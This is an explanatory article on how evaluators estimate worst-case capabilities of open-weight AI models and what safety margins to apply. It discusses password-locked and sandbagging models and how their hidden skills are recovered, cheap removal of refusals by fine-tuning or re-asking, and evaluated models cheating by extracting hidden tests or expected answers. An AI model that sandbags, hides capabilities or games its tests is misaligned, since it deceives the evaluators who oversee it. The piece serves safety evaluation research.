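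A model like gpt-oss has already had reasoning training, so an attacker can't get the same gain again. The remaining risk is that someone invents another method of similar value. Epoch AI found that reasoning helped most where a computer can check the answer, especially in mathematics and programming, and helped little on a creative writing test. About one benchmark in ten showed essentially no improvement. If the next advance follows the same pattern, it will widen the elicitation gap more for breaking into software than for troubleshooting laboratory work.

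Reasoning training has also made the 1% cost figure out of date. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models it studied probably took up to 20% more compute than their ordinary counterparts. Its later article on GPT-5, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, explains that OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training, the work done after pretraining. An attacker who wants to replicate a leading developer's current post-training may need a much larger budget than the 2023 survey suggests.

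*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents assigned to fine-tune a model. One version of the agent used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as another. The extra tokens improved results on easier mathematics and programming tests, with most of the gains coming early. On the hardest test, a mathematics competition, about 14 million additional tokens yielded one more correct answer, which could have been luck. The agents mostly refined their first approach instead of looking for a better one. An attacker with a large budget who uses an evaluator's methods may therefore gain less than one with a small budget who knows a new technique.

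### Hiding a skill and trying to recover it

None of these experiments can show how close the stronger effort came to the model's real limit, because nobody knows that limit. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding a skill whose strength they had already measured.

They trained a model to answer as well as it could when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the better performance without using the password. The share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is

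R = (elicited score − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

If a model scores 10 when locked, 50 with the password and 46 after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 90% of its hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues took models of about 7 billion parameters and hid their skill at programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. In the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information.

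Examples from one subject often unlocked others. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the rest, even when each branch had its own password. But examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked did much less. When the example answers came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that weaker model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, and more examples didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

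They also tried methods that require a way to tell good answers from bad but no examples of good ones. In one, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on its 64 best answers, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at explaining errors in code. It worked badly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it almost never produced a correct solution. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur, so an evaluator who relies on it alone may miss a skill that a handful of expert examples would reveal.

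*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes later experiments on larger models. A separate team had trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance every time. Prompting was unreliable, and neither anti-refusal training nor training on demonstrations of other tasks worked. A developer that removes a model's refusals but does not train it on the dangerous task could therefore miss a skill that one example would bring out.

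*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), fine-tuning recovered the hidden skills but steering did not.

Le and colleagues offer an explanation. In the locked models they studied, performance stays low until one feature of the internal activity passes a threshold, and adding a fixed amount to that feature often fails to reach it. When they instead set the feature to roughly its value in a model that isn't hiding anything, they recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in 11 locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which matches fine-tuning. An adjustment found with school science questions also recovered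 hidden knowledge on WMDP, the test of hazardous subjects. However, different ways of making a model underperform required different adjustments, so an evaluator can't rely on one found in another model.

These near-perfect scores may be due more to weak locks than to strong methods. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that earlier password-locked models were easy to unlock, and that success on such a model is weak evidence about more capable ones. Researchers have since built stronger locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one called circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing.

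The number of examples needed to unlock a model also depends on how it was locked. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models from scratch with the lock already in place, and these needed two to four times as many examples as models locked after their initial training. That is still few examples, but a skill hidden in a real model for some other reason might be even harder to bring out.

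### Why a missing skill is harder to add

Unlocking a skill takes little data, as does removing refusals, because in both cases the model can already do the task and one good example can show it which of its two ways of answering to use. To teach a model something it never learned, the training data has to supply the knowledge, and the model has to absorb it well enough to use it on new problems.

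*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a hidden skill and an absent one can produce identical test scores before training, and that training on more data can improve both scores. It proposes to distinguish the two cases by estimating how many bits of information about the task the model's weights gain during training. Bringing out a hidden skill may take very little data or compute, so people with few resources could do it.

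An evaluator can do a rougher version of this check by plotting the model's score against the amount of fine-tuning data. If ten examples produce most of the gain that a thousand do, the fine-tuning has probably uncovered a capability the model already had. If the score climbs slowly as the data grows, the model is probably learning the capability, and an attacker with more data may get further.

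Even skilled elicitation can't get information from a model that has never seen it and can't work it out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives the example of a task where the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. Its method, which trains a model without any human labels, did no better than guessing because the model had no way to infer this arbitrary preference. A private record of failed laboratory procedures may be similarly impossible to elicit, but an attacker who owns the record can train the model on it.

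Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their experiments don't measure the added harm possible when tools or extensive fine-tuning give a model new abilities. Their results show that a small amount of good fine-tuning can expose much of a model's hidden abilities, so evaluators can do this fine-tuning before the test instead of relying on the safety margin to account for those abilities. The results can't show how large the margin should be for skills that an attacker teaches the model.

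O'Brien and colleagues' models with filtered training data come closer to testing whether fine-tuning can teach a model what it doesn't know. An otherwise similar model trained on the unfiltered text shows roughly how well a model with full knowledge of the subject would perform, much as using the password shows what a locked model can do. By that measure, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning did not fully teach the filtered models what they had missed.

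## Expert teams as stand-ins for attackers

An assessor who can't predict what a stronger attacker would get out of a model can try to hire a team at least as strong as the attacker. If the team fails to make the model dangerous, the attacker should fail too. With such a team, the evaluator's effort E would be at least as great as the attacker's effort A, leaving no elicitation gap for the safety margin to cover.

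The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer calls an expert team that stands in for attackers a "bounding adversary". The assessor lets the team work on the model and then has to show that the team was more capable than the attackers it represents. Without that comparison, a failure shows only that the team's own methods didn't work, although a success would still show that the model can do the task. Evaluators can strengthen the comparison by giving the team things that many attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusals or the means to fine-tune it.

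### Comparing labour and skill

In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists are unlikely to get it either.

The comparison also depends on how long the attackers have. Suppose 100 contractors each work 40 hours a week for four weeks, or 16,000 hours in all, while 20 lone attackers each work 10 hours a week. The attackers would need 80 weeks to match the contractors' total, and they would have that long if they had downloaded the weights.

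Comparing total hours can overstate or understate what attackers could achieve relative to the team. Lone attackers don't pool their work, so after 80 weeks each has spent only 800 hours, and the team keeps its advantage on anything that needs sustained cooperation. But 20 strangers may try more approaches than 100 contractors, who share one manager and one set of tools and may all try the same approach.

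The team also needs expertise in both the subject and model training. A dozen virologists typing questions into a model can show what a knowledgeable user would get from it, but to show what retraining would add, they need to work with people who know how to train models.

### Methods that improve after release

Clymer limits the argument to what he calls stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Over longer periods, training methods and agent software improve, and he doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. He suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the test as they appear. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict access after a bad result. With an open-weight model, the developer could only warn defenders and change the next release.

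Clymer responds to the worry about new methods by arguing that when researchers publish a better way to fine-tune models, the red team (the people hired to attack the model as a test) can read the same papers as the terrorists. The red team only has to outdo the terrorists, who start from the same public knowledge with less skill, rather than the whole research community.

An expert team is a convincing stand-in for attackers for as long as it keeps working. Contractors hired for a pre-release test move on to other jobs, and if nobody retests the weights, later attackers will have methods that the team didn't have. Attackers can also download versions of the model that more skilled people have retrained, as in METR's example of the biology start-up, so the hours they spend themselves are a poor measure of what they could achieve.

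A state or a large criminal group may be stronger than the team. One hundred contractors is a small team compared with a national intelligence agency, and OpenAI expected most catastrophic harm from gpt-oss in cybersecurity to come from advanced groups. The assessor can't claim that the team's results bound what such groups could achieve, so the assessment again needs a safety margin. The argument works much better for unskilled attackers in the first months after a release.

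### Counting easy fixes as if someone had made them

Few evaluators can afford 100 contractors. METR has published guidelines for estimating what a moderate amount of further work would achieve, so that evaluators don't have to do all of it. Evaluators first give the model basic fine-tuning and good tools. They then read the transcripts of its failures and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

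A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix would remove it on nearly every task. Examples are an ethical refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and a model submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR calls a failure a "tradeoff" if it is easy to fix on one kind of task but the fix may cause problems on others, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

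The evaluators practise on one set of tasks and take the final score from another. In the final test, they correct every spurious failure, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They must try to fix real failures during practice, but they leave any that remain in the final test. They can treat tradeoffs as either kind of failure. An outsider can then read the failed runs to check how the evaluators classified them.

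An invented example shows how much this can change a result. It uses a scoring formula from an evaluation protocol that METR (2024) published for risks from AI systems acting on their own. The protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level four times as long as the one before. Adding up the success rates gives a total L, and the model's time horizon in hours is

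H = 4ᴸ / 60.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each level. Two of its failures on the 16-to-64-minute tasks are refusals, and in three of its failures at the next level, it submits work without checking it.

| Time the task takes a person | Raw success rate | With spurious failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–16 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 16–64 minutes | 60% | 80% |
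| About 1–4 hours | 20% | 50% |
| About 4–16 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Total L | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Time horizon H | 42 minutes | 84 minutes |

Reclassifying five runs doubles the time horizon, raising it from below one hour to above. In 2024, METR offered one hour as a very conservative limit, below which it thought a model unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, though leading models have since gone well past it. If two more failures on the longest tasks the model could do were tradeoffs, and the evaluators counted those as successes too, the horizon would be 111 minutes.

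Counting a run as a success is generous, because a model that stops refusing may still fail later in the task. One of METR's evaluators guessed, from experiments with earlier models, that a little effort would fix about half of the failures METR called spurious. If that were true of the five here, L would be 2.95 and the horizon almost exactly an hour. When a result is this close to the threshold, it is worth making the repairs and rerunning the tasks.

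The rule is less suited to dangers that depend on specialist knowledge. METR counts a lack of domain knowledge as a real failure, so a model that lacks enough virology knowledge keeps its low score, but an attacker with good data might be able to train some of that knowledge into it. METR designed the guidelines for general autonomy and meant them to cover only moderate effort, so an assessor worried about a well-funded biology attack would still need to fine-tune the model on biology. When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

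METR later used parts of the approach on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR read many of the model's failed runs and found seven tasks that were faulty or ambiguous. Dropping them raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. That probably overcorrects, since METR looked for faults only where the model had failed. When METR also counted the runs in which the model had cheated as successes, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

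Seven months later, the treatment of cheating made far more difference. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it accepted them. In some of the disputed runs, the model had extracted a task's hidden tests or expected answer. An attacker wouldn't care about breaking the rules, but finding the answer in a test file doesn't show that the model could do the work without such a file. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

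### What the evaluators declare

METR's guidelines end with the evaluators declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe any safety margin they have used is large enough to cover further elicitation. In the 2024 protocol, the test for the first declaration is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" raise the score.

METR requires evaluators to warrant only that no approach they know of would predictably produce a large gain within a week. It accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might do so. With open weights, someone probably will try that many, so the safety margin still has to cover lucky discoveries.

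Sometimes evaluators can't promise even that much. METR found in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public models it had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities, because a little work on the agent software had produced substantial gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The caution was justified, because agent software available after the release substantially improved o1-preview's coding.

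An outside team may also lack a technique that the developer already has. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this. The assurance is still useful because the developer is most likely to know of such a technique, but it can't cover anything discovered later.

### When a second team tried

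METR would ideally have a second team test the declaration by trying to beat the first team's score. The clearest published cases of a second team succeeding came from later researchers who took up an old benchmark and did better on it, not from planned checks.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, give two examples of a second team improving on reported results. Meta had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory-corruption task, and Project Zero, Google's security research team, raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, the original researchers reported up to 40%, and a later team that included Petrov and Volkov reached 92% after five weeks. Petrov and Volkov attribute both InterCode results to GPT-4o, but the first dates from 2023, before that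 model existed, so a better model probably accounts for some of the gain.

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then invited several teams to compete at once. Their March 2025 contest for AI agents had 20 hacking challenges and $7,500 in prizes. They had set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half the challenges, but it solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. An evaluator relying on Palisade's forecast would have estimated that the models could solve about 50% of the challenges, when other agents could solve 95%.

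More work did not lead to a higher score in that contest. One entrant spent 17 hours designing an agent and another spent about 500, and both solved 19 challenges. Claude Code, which Palisade adapted for the competition only by prompting it, also solved 19.

But those scores were too close to the maximum to show how much the agents differed. In a harder competition the same month, the agent that had taken 500 hours solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade hadn't built its software to do that. An assessor who needs to know what extra effort would achieve should therefore use a test on which even the best team scores well below the maximum.

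The harder competition also gives a rough check on METR's rule. A failure caused by this kind of missing software looks spurious. If Palisade had counted all of the roughly 41 affected challenges as successes, its agent's score would have risen from 5 to about 46, more than twice the 20 that the best agent solved. Repairing the software and trying again would have given a much better estimate. But only two teams took part, and a stronger one might have solved more.

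A second elicitation effort doesn't always find more capability than the first. METR found no more when it replaced its own software with Claude Code and Codex. This was only a partial check on METR's elicitation, because companies build those agents mainly for people who supervise the work, while METR's tasks run unsupervised. METR also didn't try the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for its coding agent, though it doubted that version would more than double the time horizon.

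If a second team tries and fails to beat the first team's score, that should reassure an assessor only somewhat. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a large, easy improvement exists, and that the second team would find it 60% of the time if it did. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the improvement exists falls to about 15% (0.12/0.82). It would fall less if both teams had read the same papers and used the same tools, because they would then tend to miss the same things.

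Contests are a cheap way to get more varied attempts, but some capable people won't enter. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for offensive security to join its contest, and none accepted, though one it hadn't invited did join. Criminals with a good method have even less reason to reveal it. Open contests would also be a poor way to test for biological weapons risks, since the winning entry might be dangerous.

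### Staff, time and access in practice

To judge whether a team could stand in for a given attacker, an outsider needs to know how many people worked on the model, for how long, and with what skills and access. Recent accounts from METR and SecureBio give more detail on dates and access than on labour.

| Evaluation | Time | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on six DeepSeek and Qwen models, June 2025 | About one workday of elicitation per model | Open-weight models through a hosted service | Mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as capable as leading models of late 2024 |
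| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | Pre-release versions, some with visible reasoning | Time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Eight days | Two pre-release versions with biological content filtering off | Beat all expert scores on tests of biology knowledge |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated | The final version and a "railfree" one, with visible reasoning | No robust time horizon |

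A workday per model is far less time than an attacker could spend, and METR warned that other agent software might get much better performance from the DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR ran each model 1,048 times, so the evaluation used a lot of computing but little human ingenuity. That was adequate for comparing models, but it can't set an upper limit on what someone could do with the downloaded weights.

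A two-week testing period can also be cut short. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max being tested and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Its published account details this timetable but doesn't give the number of staff or the hours they worked. Neither this account nor the one on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions any fine-tuning by METR, so both are weak evidence about an attacker who could retrain the model.

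In biology, developers rely heavily on experts. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes expert red teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. The experts therefore didn't have to determine the most that any attacker could achieve.

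Anthropic used expert red teaming again for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, along with two uplift trials. The red teaming involved at least 12 experts, who gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. In a trial on virology protocols, participants using the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and none produced a complete protocol. The average was 5.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, which came out between the two. Since Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, a difference of about one error may not mean much.

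MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's later finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. It concluded that the finding depended mostly on the model's failures in red teaming with experts and non-experts, especially its poor strategic judgement. A few experts are a less convincing stand-in for a well-resourced weapons team than 100 contractors are for lone terrorists. The same evidence would be even weaker support for publishing a model's weights.

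A team's effort includes computing as well as labour. According to OpenAI, when the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget for its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A skilled team with a small computing allowance could therefore do worse than a less skilled attacker who can run the model for longer.

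Government institutes have been careful not to present their tests as a bound on what attackers could achieve. In their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned readers not to treat them as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

A team's membership can also change quickly. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio's AI group tripled its headcount in 2025, adding people in virology, machine learning, software and policy. Results from before that expansion came from a much smaller team, so evaluations under the same name may not represent the same level of effort.

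Better reporting would make these comparisons possible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks developers' reports against STREAM, a published list of what a report on such tests should disclose. It notes that several companies already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI institutes, and argues that a wider group of reviewers could find improvements. For the bounding argument, the most useful additions would be the team's person-hours, relevant expertise, computing budget and failed approaches. Developers could give most of these in general terms without helping an attacker.

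## What was learned after open-weight models were released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the developer's estimate of worst-case capability by trying to exceed it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with the company's own training software. More than a year later, there is almost no public evidence on whether anyone else could fine-tune the model to higher capability in these areas. There is more evidence on how cheaply people can remove refusals, and on what newer open-weight models can do without any fine-tuning.

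### What would count as a failed margin

A margin has failed if someone modifies the model and it scores well above the developer's worst case on a test with the same questions, marking and number of attempts. The tools and training don't have to match, because the margin is supposed to cover improvements in both.

The invented model described earlier scored 58 after fine-tuning, against a threshold of 70 and with a margin of 5 points. If a modified version later scores 61, the developer underestimated what fine-tuning could achieve, but by less than the margin. If it scores 66, the margin was too small, but the decision to release the model was still right because the score is below the threshold. If it scores 74, the model is above the threshold and the decision was wrong.

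Failure is harder to define for gpt-oss because OpenAI gave no figure for its safety margin. OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned version scored 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench. If another modified version scored 30%, it would show that OpenAI had missed about 4 points of achievable performance. A score above o3's 32.2% would be more serious, because OpenAI's argument relied on gpt-oss staying below o3.

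A later score below the developer's worst case is much less informative, because the second team may have had less money or skill than the developer.

### Why silence proves little

People who make a model dangerous on purpose have good reasons not to publish their scores. They also don't need to run the model anywhere that others can see it. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out, people can copy open weights, pass them on and run them on private systems beyond monitoring. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

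Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has made a certain model dangerous, and a 5% chance that the public would hear about it within a year if so. If a year passes without such news, the assessor's estimate should fall only to about 19% (0.19/0.99).

Well-meaning researchers may also keep their results private. OpenAI withheld its fine-tuned weights and most details of its method, and an outside team that did better would have even more reason to withhold its own. The absence of a known attack is also weak evidence, because catastrophic attacks are rare with or without AI, and investigators might never learn which model an attacker had used.

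People also lose interest in a model as newer ones are released. As of June 2026, the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity that AISI had tested was Z.AI's GLM-5.2. AISI estimated that it trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models AISI tested in 2025. Someone planning an attack in late 2026 would probably start from a newer model than gpt-oss, so few people are likely still testing how capable attackers could make gpt-oss.

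### The $500 experiment on Kimi K2.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, so there was no developer estimate of the worst case to check. In an evaluation published in 2026, an independent team found that the model's dual-use abilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, were similar to those of leading closed models of the time, but that it refused fewer weapons-related requests. The team then removed most of the remaining refusals with roughly $500 of fine-tuning.

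In the experiment, a team removed K2.5's refusals for about $500, and someone else may find a cheaper method. Even $1 million, the bottom of the seven-figure range that OpenAI assumed, is 2,000 times as much. A developer can't plausibly argue that a $500 step is too expensive to include in its own test. K2.5 is far too large to run on the single chip that gpt-oss needs, but its size evidently provided little protection.

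Getting past some models' refusals may cost less than $500. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its cybersecurity tests of open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI overcame the refusal by asking again a few times.

But the $500 experiment doesn't establish an upper limit on how capable K2.5 could become. Anti-refusal training makes a model answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines uplift as what a model adds beyond the information a person could assemble from ordinary public sources, and notes that "confident nonsense carries no uplift." To estimate the upper limit, the team would also have needed to train K2.5 on the dangerous subjects, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

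### The government evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. The agencies had therefore tested the hosted model before outsiders could modify it.

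CAISI (2026) reports two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
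|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model could run its own code, the most severe outcome | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The agencies ran only some of their tests on K3, citing specifics of its hosting setup that they don't explain. As a result, K3's overall cybersecurity score comes from ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores combine more tasks from more areas, so K3's confidence interval is wider.

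That interval covers only the uncertainty about the model as the agencies tested it, so it can't serve as a safety margin. Testing K3 on a thousand more tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't show what fine-tuning could add. A cautious assessor would add the margin to the upper end of the interval.

CAISI's account mentions no fine-tuning of K3. The agencies could not have fine-tuned it on their own systems at that point unless Moonshot had given them the weights early. Anti-refusal training would probably have made little difference, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Better agent software or training on real exploits might have made a bigger difference.

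AISI judged that its other tests of open-weight models probably underestimated the models' maximum ability slightly, because it had made no specific effort to improve their performance. The underestimate may be more than slight, since other teams that reran old hacking tests with better software sometimes raised the scores by tens of points.

The average of 17 steps also makes K3 look less dangerous than its best attempt does. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which AISI estimated would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 20 attempts with either would cost less than $1,000.

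On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert someone. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also contained a deliberately built route to the goal, and the evaluators gave the model its initial access. The agencies conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions.

The result on ExploitBench is more reassuring, but a score of zero out of 41 doesn't mean success is impossible. A model that could exploit 7% of such flaws to run its own code would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

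AISI said in July that it intended to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public. As of 26 October 2026, its blog listed no such test. The joint assessment is a useful starting measurement for K3, but nobody appears to have published the second measurement needed to see how much an attacker could add.

### A skill that Moonshot trimmed

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, offers an unusually good opportunity to check a developer's work. Moonshot announced the model on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. He noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were released.

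An outsider with the weights could fine-tune the model on exploit writing and measure what share of the lost ability returns, as researchers do with password-locked models.

There are reasons to expect a high share. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, so the model probably keeps much of the general skill that exploit writing requires. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the pretraining data of open-weight protein models was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning." Those models are very different from K3.1 Pro, and filtering keeps knowledge out from the start instead of suppressing it later. Still, if fine-tuning can teach a model what was filtered out of its training data, it can probably also restore something the model once did well.

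An attacker could also use K3 instead of the new model, K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, and K3's weights are already public. So the trimming can limit the risk K3.1 Pro adds, but not the risk from K3.

### The missing scores for gpt-oss

Nobody appears to have published biology or cybersecurity scores for a modified gpt-oss that match OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's forecast therefore remains unchecked.

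"Uncensored" versions of open-weight models are common, and Wallace and colleagues cite several that predate gpt-oss, including a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained by the search company Perplexity. But their makers mostly want a model that answers more questions, so they have little reason to test whether it has become better at troubleshooting a virus culture.

Many readily available tests would also give misleading comparisons. WMDP, the usual public test of hazardous knowledge, was part of OpenAI's training data for the hostile biology model, along with questions from several other public sets. A high WMDP score for a modified gpt-oss would not show that its makers had outdone OpenAI, which reported no score on that test. The tests that OpenAI did report are harder for an outsider to repeat:

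| Test | Score after OpenAI's fine-tuning | Difficulty for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 28.2% | OpenAI used its own short-answer version, had GPT-4o mark it, and blocked some sites with relevant protocols |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7% | The laboratory procedures are not online |
| Tacit knowledge and long written answers | 75.7% and 71.5% | OpenAI developed the questions with Gryphon Scientific, so an outsider would probably need its help |
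| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points below o3 | Solutions are online, so the evaluator has to block them as OpenAI did |

A proper follow-up would first run OpenAI's tests on the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version of the model and warn that their figures are not exactly comparable with the final version's. Retesting the released model would show how much of any later difference in scores came from the model version or the grading.

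The evaluators would then remove the refusals and test the model with the best agent software available now, without any other training. This would measure what more than a year of public progress in tools had added to unchanged weights. Next they would train the model on biology or hacking at several budgets, perhaps $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and repeat the tests after each. They would need to record the data, labour and computing used for each version. Otherwise they could tell from a higher score that OpenAI had missed something, but not which attackers could exploit it.

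The follow-up also needs enough questions. OpenAI used 52 to compare models with experts on TroubleshootingBench. With two separate samples of that size, the difference between its worst case of about 26% and the experts' 36% could easily be chance. Ruling that out with the usual 95% confidence would take a gap of roughly 18 points, so a modified gpt-oss could match the experts without clearly beating OpenAI's worst case. The full set has three questions for each procedure, or 156 in all, which would reduce the required gap to about 10 points if the questions were independent.

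Comparing the models question by question would also help, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. OpenAI would have to supply its results for each question, since it never released the hostile model.

Someone would also need to check the transcripts for cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. If a modified model found an answer online, OpenAI's margin would look too small when it wasn't. For biology, the evaluators could publish the scores and the approximate effort while keeping the training data and the weights private, as OpenAI did.

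## Buffers in company policies and regulation

Developers have had to choose safety margins with almost no record of how wrong earlier estimates were. For about a year, Anthropic used a fixed sixfold buffer in compute. Google DeepMind describes a buffer but doesn't publish its size, and the European Union asks for a safety margin without specifying how large it should be.

### How a multiplicative buffer works

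A buffer is a safety margin stated as a multiple, usually of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) counts a change as multiplying effective compute by K if it improves a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks as much as K times the training compute would. The company said the best way to measure this was an open research question.

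Suppose a developer's models would reach a dangerous capability threshold at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or stop by the time a model reaches 100 units. In general, a model with effective compute K passes with buffer B only if

B × K < K_T,

where K_T is the effective compute at which models reach the threshold. Nobody knows K_T in advance. The developer has to estimate it from the scores of smaller models, or design an easier test that a model should start to pass at about 100 units.

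If every tenfold increase in compute adds b points to a score, a B-fold compute buffer equals b log₁₀ B points. On the mathematics test where 200 times the compute added 20 points, a sixfold buffer equals about 6.8 points. If a tenfold increase added 20 points, the same buffer would equal 15.6. Tying the margin to compute makes sense if the developer is worried about its own next training run, but less sense for malicious fine-tuning, because specialist data can raise a score that additional general training would hardly change.

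The developer also needs a rule for how often to test, because growth between tests uses up some of the buffer. If it tests again whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, a model that just passes at 100 units could grow to 400 before the next test, leaving only a factor of 1.5 before the threshold. Any gains from better prompts, tools or fine-tuning in that period have to fit within that factor.

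### Anthropic's sixfold buffer and its replacement

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It has since changed both its testing schedule and its margin:

| Policy versions | When Anthropic tests or reports | Margin for what the test missed |
|---|---|---|
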